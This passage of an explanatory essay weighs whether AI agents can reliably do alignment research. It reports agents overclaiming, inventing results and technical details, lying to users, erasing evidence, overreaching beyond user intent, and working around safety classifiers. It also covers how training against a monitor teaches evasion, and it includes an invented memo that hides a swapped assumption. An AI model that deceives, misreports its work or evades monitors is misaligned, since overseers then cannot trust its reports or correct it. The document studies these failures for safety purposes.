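The forecast concerns tasks that are as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones, so a better score on a fixed set of tasks would not be enough to prove him right. He also thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks that are very hard to check, and somewhat likely to persist on tasks that are quite hard to check.

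METR published a broader assessment, its *Frontier Risk Report*, in May. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It collected incidents from public documents, the companies and its own tests, then rated each one for "overreach" and "deceptiveness". Overreach meant how far an agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted. Deceptiveness covered steps to avoid detection, such as lying to users, erasing evidence or discouraging someone from looking into a false statement.

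METR drew on evidence from more companies and concluded that agents routinely deceived or overreached on hard tasks, which supports Greenblatt's account. METR also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, which fits his view that the agents are not pursuing a hidden plan. But the assessment covers February and March 2026, so it cannot show whether the behaviour has improved since then.

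The evidence on later models is mixed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 within days of Greenblatt's post, and one commenter on the Redwood Research page found that it had improved on some of his complaints, particularly by less often doing only part of the work. The commenter had earlier heard from one of Anthropic's suppliers of training tasks that Anthropic had introduced rules against some of these behaviours.

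Reports about Anthropic's more powerful Mythos models are less reassuring. *Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo* likens Anthropic's description of misbehaviour by Mythos Preview to Greenblatt's account. A commenter described one case in which the model had never started a subtask and, when the user asked why it was taking so long, invented technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. Some of these cases came from early versions of the model, and the final version may not behave this way. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for two later models, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers to complete a task, although it did better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated alignment tests.

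Overclaiming also persists where researchers can measure it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers eight models and 100 research tasks, recorded 625 cases of overclaiming, one of the most common failures, and 125 of invented results. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), whose tests included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, found that agents that had not opened every file in a review gave a misleading account of their coverage 80.4% of the time.

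Greenblatt's 70% forecast runs until April 2027 and could still come true. The prediction about very hard-to-check work will be harder to settle, because someone would first have to recognise the bad work. Greenblatt thinks developers will eventually need evaluations for these tasks and expects such evaluations to be hard to build.

He doubts that commercial pressure alone will solve the problem. Companies might collect better training data for capabilities tasks that are fairly easy to verify, which would do little for conceptual safety work. Methods that make good behaviour carry over from one kind of task to another would help much more. The LessWrong recommendation adds that customers mostly complain about faults they can point to, but might still notice a model whose work was better in ways they couldn't describe.

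### What the critics dispute

Few commenters on the Redwood Research page deny that the behaviour exists. The longest reply comes from an AI company employee, apparently Sam Marks of Anthropic, who sometimes describes current models as "pretty aligned". He found the behaviour more common than he had thought, but argues that people should also count the problems that have not appeared. For instance, he sees no sign that current models pursue harmful goals across many situations. He considers overselling less worrying because it is less strategic, and so easier to detect and measure, and because it mainly makes models less useful.

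Marks compares overselling with deliberate scheming, but even if overselling is easier to detect, most readers of a conceptual argument could still miss it. He does not think current models are aligned enough to automate alignment research, and he worries that developers will fail to make them good at tasks that are hard to evaluate. Greenblatt agreed with much of Marks's reply but found the absence of scheming less reassuring because he had not expected models at this level to scheme much.

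Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, largely agrees with Marks. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. In the comments, he says the problem Greenblatt describes is real and relatively easy to observe, and that developers are making progress on it. He adds that people are giving models more important work, including alignment research, faster than the problem is shrinking.

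Wei Dai, another commenter, thinks that models' lack of skill could be the more serious danger. Users can notice overselling even on easy tasks, so developers will have a reason to fix it. If they do fix it, models might sincerely try to solve hard alignment problems and still produce flawed solutions that look right both to people and to the models themselves. Asking such a model about flaws would not help, because it would not know of any.

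Greenblatt has a similar concern about the near future. In a scenario he calls "Slopolis", very capable AIs produce poor work that looks good in fields where experts often disagree, and the AIs may not recognise that it is poor. John Wentworth had earlier warned about research of this kind.

### An invented example: a memo about oversight

In an invented case, a company wants a weaker AI model to monitor a stronger research agent. It plans to keep training the agent by rewarding work that the monitor approves. It asks another AI to write a memo on whether this would be safe.

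The company has already tested the monitor on an agent without the planned training, and the monitor caught 970 of 1,000 flawed pieces of work. The memo first describes the planned training correctly. Several pages later, it states that "the monitor catches 97% of flawed work", calculates that very few flaws will get through, and concludes that the scheme is safe.

The argument holds only if the monitor still catches 97% of flawed work after the company has trained the agent on the monitor's verdicts. This is hard to defend given METR's warning about training against a monitor. The memo relies on an unstated assumption that is easier to defend, that the monitor catches 97% before this training. If the training caused the monitor to miss half of the flawed pieces it used to catch, 515 of every 1,000 would get through instead of 30.

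A hurried reader would see a correct description of the plan, a real test result and accurate arithmetic. To notice the swap, they would need to look up the test and compare its agent with the one in the plan. Naming the tested agent beside the 97% would make this much easier, but the AI that wrote the memo would have to do that.

A domain expert would know that training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it, so they would have a good chance of noticing the swap with enough time to read the full argument and not only the summary. But noticing it would show only that the memo had failed to prove its conclusion. To find out whether the scheme is safe, the company could train a small agent on the monitor's verdicts and measure the detection rate again. Experts might still disagree about whether the result would hold for a much stronger agent.

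A second AI would need the company's original request, the test report and the memo, along with an instruction to check whether each step relies on the conditions the company described. If it received only the memo and a request for general comments, it might accept a confident statement that the 97% was a cautious estimate. Greenblatt's experience suggests that naming the type of flaw would help a great deal, but the user would have to think of it in advance. The instruction might also miss a different swap, such as a change in what "flawed work" means in the memo.

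The user could also ask the AI that wrote the memo whether the 97% applies to an agent trained on the monitor's verdicts. If the AI behaved like the agents Greenblatt describes, it would probably admit that the figure does not apply, but a user who knew to ask would already have spotted the problem.

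## Whether review and repeated research would catch the errors

A misleading memo does little damage if a later reviewer or experiment exposes the flaw before anyone acts on it. Mistakes in scientific papers are often found this way by other researchers. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that this correction process may fail when AI agents do the alignment research. Their argument is theoretical, and the paper includes no experiments.

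### How honest agents could produce false assurance

The paper considers a company that uses its current agents, alongside human researchers, to study its next and more capable model. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which here means an estimate of how likely the new model is to be free of hidden aims. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. None of the agents doing the research is trying to sabotage it, but the company could still end up trusting a dangerous model:

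1. Nobody can safely observe the thing that matters, which is whether the new model would do serious harm if it could. Researchers have to infer this from proxies.
2. The inference is hard to check. Someone must judge, for instance, how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one, and people's judgement on such questions is systematically flawed.
3. Developers train agents partly on human approval. Where approval is a poor guide to correctness, this training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch.
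4. The research therefore looks sound to reviewers, and so does the safety assessment that rests on it.

In the experiment that trained a model on approval, people accepted more wrong answers after the training. This result supports the third step, though the training had serious faults. More generally, METR warns that training against any detector can leave behind the gaming that the detector misses.

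The third step can happen even if the research improves. Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 50 errors and miss 50. Training on their verdicts then cuts the obvious errors to 10 but has no effect on the subtle ones. Reviewers now catch 14 errors and miss 46. The work has improved, but someone who sees the number of caught errors fall from 50 to 14 might think it had become more than three times as reliable, even though almost as many errors reach the safety assessment as before. The outcome would be worse if training also taught the agent to make its obvious errors subtle.

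### Other reasons AI errors may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains undetected errors. They give four reasons, besides training on approval, to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find.

Reviewers look for the mistakes they know human colleagues tend to make, so they may miss unfamiliar ones that agents might make, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose. This problem should shrink as people gain experience with agents, although each new model may make new kinds of mistakes.

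Agents' outputs are also likely to be correlated. Copies of one model share weights, training data and tendencies, so a second copy may miss the same errors as the first. People share biases too, but a field with many research groups has more variety than a thousand copies of one model.

Agents can write papers much faster than people can read them, which puts pressure on reviewers to hurry. A safety assessment that draws on hundreds of papers also has more hidden connections among its sources than one that draws on five.

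The last reason is that a solution for very capable AI might depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all. This is a prediction about future systems, and the paper gives no current example.

The problem could grow when agents begin to invent the measures they optimise. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, people chose the measure, performance gap recovered, and the agents tried to raise it. An agent that chose its own measure might define honesty as agreement between a model's reasoning and its final answer. A model could then score perfectly by stating the same falsehood in both. Other agents might find ten training methods that raise the score, and a reviewer who reran all ten would confirm every result. Hidden test questions would not expose the flaw if they were scored with the same measure.

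People who set the goals and choose the measures can prevent some of this. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that even routine tasks, such as running an automated audit, involve many judgements.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They give no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how much this shared assumption can matter.

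Suppose each paper reports a result that is certain to appear if the model is safe and has a one-in-three chance of appearing if it is not. Each independent result then triples the odds that the model is safe. Ten of them raise even odds to 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is false, all ten results would appear even for an unsafe model. The probability of seeing all ten results from an unsafe model is:

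0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.100015

The odds of safety are 1 divided by this number, or about 10 to 1. The chance that the model is unsafe is therefore about one in 11, when it had seemed to be about one in 59,000.

| Number of papers | Odds of safety if the papers are independent | Odds with a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
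| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 10 to 1 |

After the first few papers, more research of the same kind adds almost nothing. Testing the assumption itself would help much more. If testing reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the ten papers would give odds of about 100 to 1. Relying on different assumptions also helps. If five papers relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false, the odds would be about 93 to 1.

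Both remedies require someone to identify the assumption the papers share. This is easy if ten papers name the same theory, but harder if the connection is a habit all the agents picked up in training. The connections between papers can also change. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new model that learns to manipulate its own training. Every paper that had treated this as impossible would then fail at the same time.

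A company could make the connections easier to trace by asking an agent to pick out a few key papers, but it would then depend on the agent's choice. In AI debate, two models argue and a person judges the decisive point. Debate can break a question into smaller ones, but Bowkis and colleagues say existing versions have no good way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated.

Treating correlated evidence as independent may be an honest error, but it could also become a form of gaming. If developers reward agents for convincing safety assessments, the version that reports 59,049 to 1 may earn more approval than the one that reports 10 to 1, unless the judge notices the mistake.

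### Is checking easier than producing?

A long-standing reply to such worries is that people can recognise good alignment research without being able to produce it. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, calls evaluating this research "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance. The three expected human researchers to spend less time doing research and more time reviewing the work of AI systems. Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, made the same claim in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

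They had some evidence that AI assistance works. When a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, people found 50% more flaws on average, and the comments still helped when people had deliberately written plausible but wrong summaries. The three also warned that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases in the assistant.

In some fields, checking work is clearly easier than producing it. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that others can check in weeks. Carlsmith gives the example of Einstein's theory of relativity, a conceptual breakthrough that other physicists could still evaluate with mathematics and observations.

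John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is much less confident about alignment. His essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment research to an AI would similarly be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. They would not notice when the project had failed, and trying again would not help because they would see nothing to fix.

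Wentworth thinks a client who understands somewhat more will usually do somewhat better, so he advises people to build up their own knowledge of the hardest parts of alignment. A review posted below his essay objects that he underrates checking. The reviewer argues that if people could not recognise a good idea more easily than invent it, even someone who had fully solved alignment could not convince anyone else.

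Checking research is probably easier than producing it in most cases, but it also has to be reliable enough for the decision that depends on it. Suppose only 1% of an agent's proposals are sound, and reviewers judge 95% of the sound ones and 95% of the flawed ones correctly. Out of 10,000 proposals, they would accept 95 of the 100 sound ones and 495 of the 9,900 flawed ones, or about five flawed proposals for every sound one.

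In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth applies this concern to what he calls "slop", work that looks fine but does not solve the problem. He thinks slop is more likely to lead to catastrophe than deliberate scheming by early powerful AI. He imagines a researcher who asks the AI to find flaws in its own proposal or to prove that it will work. The AI responds with arguments that satisfy the researcher but have subtle holes, because such arguments are much easier to find than a real solution. Wentworth offers a scenario rather than data, but Greenblatt had a similar experience with misleading write-ups that partly persuaded reviewers.

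Much of this disagreement arises because people have different parts of alignment research in mind. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual work. He considers alignment researchers unusually well placed to test empirical claims, since they can look inside a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Leike's claim looks plausible for empirical research.

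For conceptual research, Wentworth's worry is more convincing. *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025) presents a similar worry before replying to it. It cites a 2021 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two well-known alignment researchers, about how quickly AI would take off. Readers were confused about which of them was right. An AI that wrote at their level might leave its reviewers just as unsure.

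Leike takes some of this into account in his more recent *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, even though its oversight work focused on them for much of 2025. He counts automated alignment research among these tasks. But he thinks researchers can get a long way without solving the general problem, because they can already measure progress in several areas. In other areas, they could write a list of grading criteria, let agents optimise against it and revise it until it was hard to game. They could also have agents replicate the most interesting results many times.

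These measures would catch many errors, especially lucky results. But revising the criteria works only if someone notices the gaming. Anthropic's team had the correct labels when it looked for exploits in the weak-to-strong task, but a team grading arguments about future models would have no equivalent.

### Can people still read the work?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, believes that researchers have not yet faced the hardest version of the problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it. AI assistance is useful for some transcripts because they are so long, but people can still understand the actions in them. When a person can read a transcript and see that something is wrong, researchers have ground truth they can use to fix the problem. Leike agrees that people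 can still read and understand what models produce.

Hubinger is mainly discussing whether a model behaved badly, which is often easier to judge than whether its research is right. If an agent deletes a file without permission, a person who reads that part of the transcript can see it. But a person can understand every sentence of the invented memo about oversight and still overlook that its 97% figure comes from a different agent. People may also fail to read the right part of a record they could understand, as Arcadia's researcher found.

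Leike also argues that the first automated researchers don't need to be smarter than people. They only have to match human alignment researchers, who can judge the work because it is in their own field. This is a good reply to the worry about arguments that nobody can follow, at least for the early stages, but a weaker one to the worries about volume and correlated errors. A thousand human-level agents could still write more than people can read and make the same mistake in all of it.

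Hubinger himself expects direct review to stop working once AI systems are smarter than the people overseeing them, because the problems may be too subtle to spot and researchers will have no reliable way to obtain ground truth. He recommends preparing by experimenting on models deliberately made misaligned. He also supports automating alignment research but thinks people should keep working on its hardest problems themselves, partly because they could not otherwise tell how well the agents were doing. This last point is close to Wentworth's advice about expertise, although Hubinger is more hopeful about the plan as a whole.

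### Human research has the same faults

A critic can fairly point out that human scientists also want approval, share assumptions and choose tests that favour their theories. Carlsmith adds that anyone who expects human researchers to solve alignment without AI must already believe people can recognise a solution. If people can't recognise one, keeping AI out of the research would not remove the problem.

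Carlsmith answers that people rarely judge work by its content alone, and also consider how someone produced it. He imagines a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems unlikely to be capable of inventing it. If the suspect could easily invent such a story, the same details would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a reviewer usually has reason to think that a colleague was trying to get the right answer. Reviewers can less easily assume this of an agent, given how often agents have oversold their work or gamed a score. The same paper can therefore deserve less trust when an agent wrote it, even before anyone has found a mistake.

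Agents also have advantages over human colleagues in this respect. A developer can keep a complete log of what an agent did, rerun its work from any point, question a copy of it and examine its internal activity. Carlsmith hopes these methods will eventually provide good evidence about whether an agent is really trying to do the task.

Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research, but they suggest experiments that could help. One would use tasks that only experts can judge and test which review methods bring non-experts' judgments closer to the experts'. Another would use research that people finished after the agents' training data ended, so the results are known but the agents could not have memorised them. In a third, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team would try to find them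 with AI help, which could also show what kinds of error survive review.

### What psychology shows about self-correction

Science has often recovered from bad judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could correct the mistake because the idea made testable predictions. Bowkis and colleagues think self-correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to verify, such as psychology.

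Psychology is a useful comparison because it seldom has a measurement like a kernel's runtime that can expose a false claim. In 2015 a large group called the Open Science Collaboration published its attempt to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals' 2008 issues. While 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning one unlikely to arise by chance alone, only 36% of the repeated studies did. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was wrong, since the two studies may differ in ways that matter or the new one may have missed a real effect by chance. But the gap was much too large for these reasons to explain entirely, and it persuaded many psychologists that their journals had been printing unreliable results.

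Investigators have also found bad work by examining the data. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. One experiment used mileage figures from a car insurer's customers. In 2020 members of the original team reported that new experiments had failed to find the effect, and released the old data. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, published strong evidence that someone had made up the mileage figures. Customers seemed equally likely to have driven any distance up to 50,000 miles, and none had driven further. Real mileages cluster around typical distances, with a few much higher. The journal retracted the paper.

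These cases count against a strict version of the argument about hard measures. Repeating the experiments and comparing the data with what real data look like was enough to show that the work was bad, even without a clear score. In alignment research, for example, Chandna and colleagues found the faults in the trained-on-approval experiment by reading its code and running a corrected version, about a year after the original paper appeared.

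But correction in psychology was slow. Seven years passed between the original 100 studies and the published results of the repeats, and nine between the paper on signing forms and the exposure of problems in its data. In the meantime, other researchers could cite and build on the findings. Both methods also work best on claims about data, and a purely conceptual argument has no experiment to repeat.

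AI could make self-correction much faster. An agent can rerun a machine-learning experiment in hours or days, and a company could routinely have agents repeat every important result. A comment below Leike's post explains why this may help less than it sounds. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If closely related models do the original work and the repeats, they may all make the same mistake. As with the ten papers, repeating a flawed test a hundred times would make its result look more certain without making it more likely to be true.

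The commenter adds that questionable judgements are spread throughout a project, from the structure of the code to the choice of what to plot, so reviewers cannot pick out the risky part and check only that. Using models from different developers, or having people design some of the repeats from scratch, would probably help, but the reviewers might still share assumptions common to the whole field.

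### Why a late correction may cost more

A psychologist who believes a false result about signing forms may waste a few years of work. Carlsmith similarly compares alignment research with capabilities research. If gaming ruins a training run, the team loses time and money but can try again, whereas a company may not get another chance if gaming leaves a critical flaw in the case for deploying a dangerous model.

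Charlie Griffin, who wrote a note on this subject for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, describes some alignment tasks as "unsafe to verify". His *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) suggests that alignment research may lack tasks whose real outcomes can safely be used as feedback.

Errors could also accumulate, because each model helps to assess its successor. If a company released a new model every six months and a mistake took seven years to surface, as in psychology, the company would release 14 models before anyone noticed. Even with a one-year delay, it would release two. Each of those models might help to produce research that relied on the mistake, and each would be able to do more harm than the one before it.

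This argument applies only to errors that stay hidden until the damage is severe and irreversible, and people disagree about how likely those are. Leike expects the change from today's models to automated researchers to be fairly continuous, which would let developers improve their safeguards gradually. If he is right, many mistakes should first appear in small, recoverable ways. Wentworth doubts this because he expects methods that work on one generation of AI to fail on only slightly different ones, and he thinks the systems that would really test those methods are too dangerous to experiment on.

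Carlsmith suggests a way to find some of these errors before anyone relies on the work. He would start by automating empirical alignment research, where feedback is good, and then use the resulting agents to improve how people evaluate conceptual research. For instance, researchers could write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, find readers who overlook them, and test whether AI assistance helps those readers notice the mistakes. They could also build simulated societies, ask AI systems to forecast what will happen in them, and run the simulations to check the forecasts.

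Such experiments would show which kinds of assistance make people better judges of arguments, and could do so in weeks instead of years. As with planted flaws in models, the inserted mistakes might differ from natural ones, and the simulated societies would be much simpler than the real one. Carlsmith recognises that the fields most like conceptual alignment research are the hardest to test in this way, because their experts agree less about which work is good and can seldom look up the answer.
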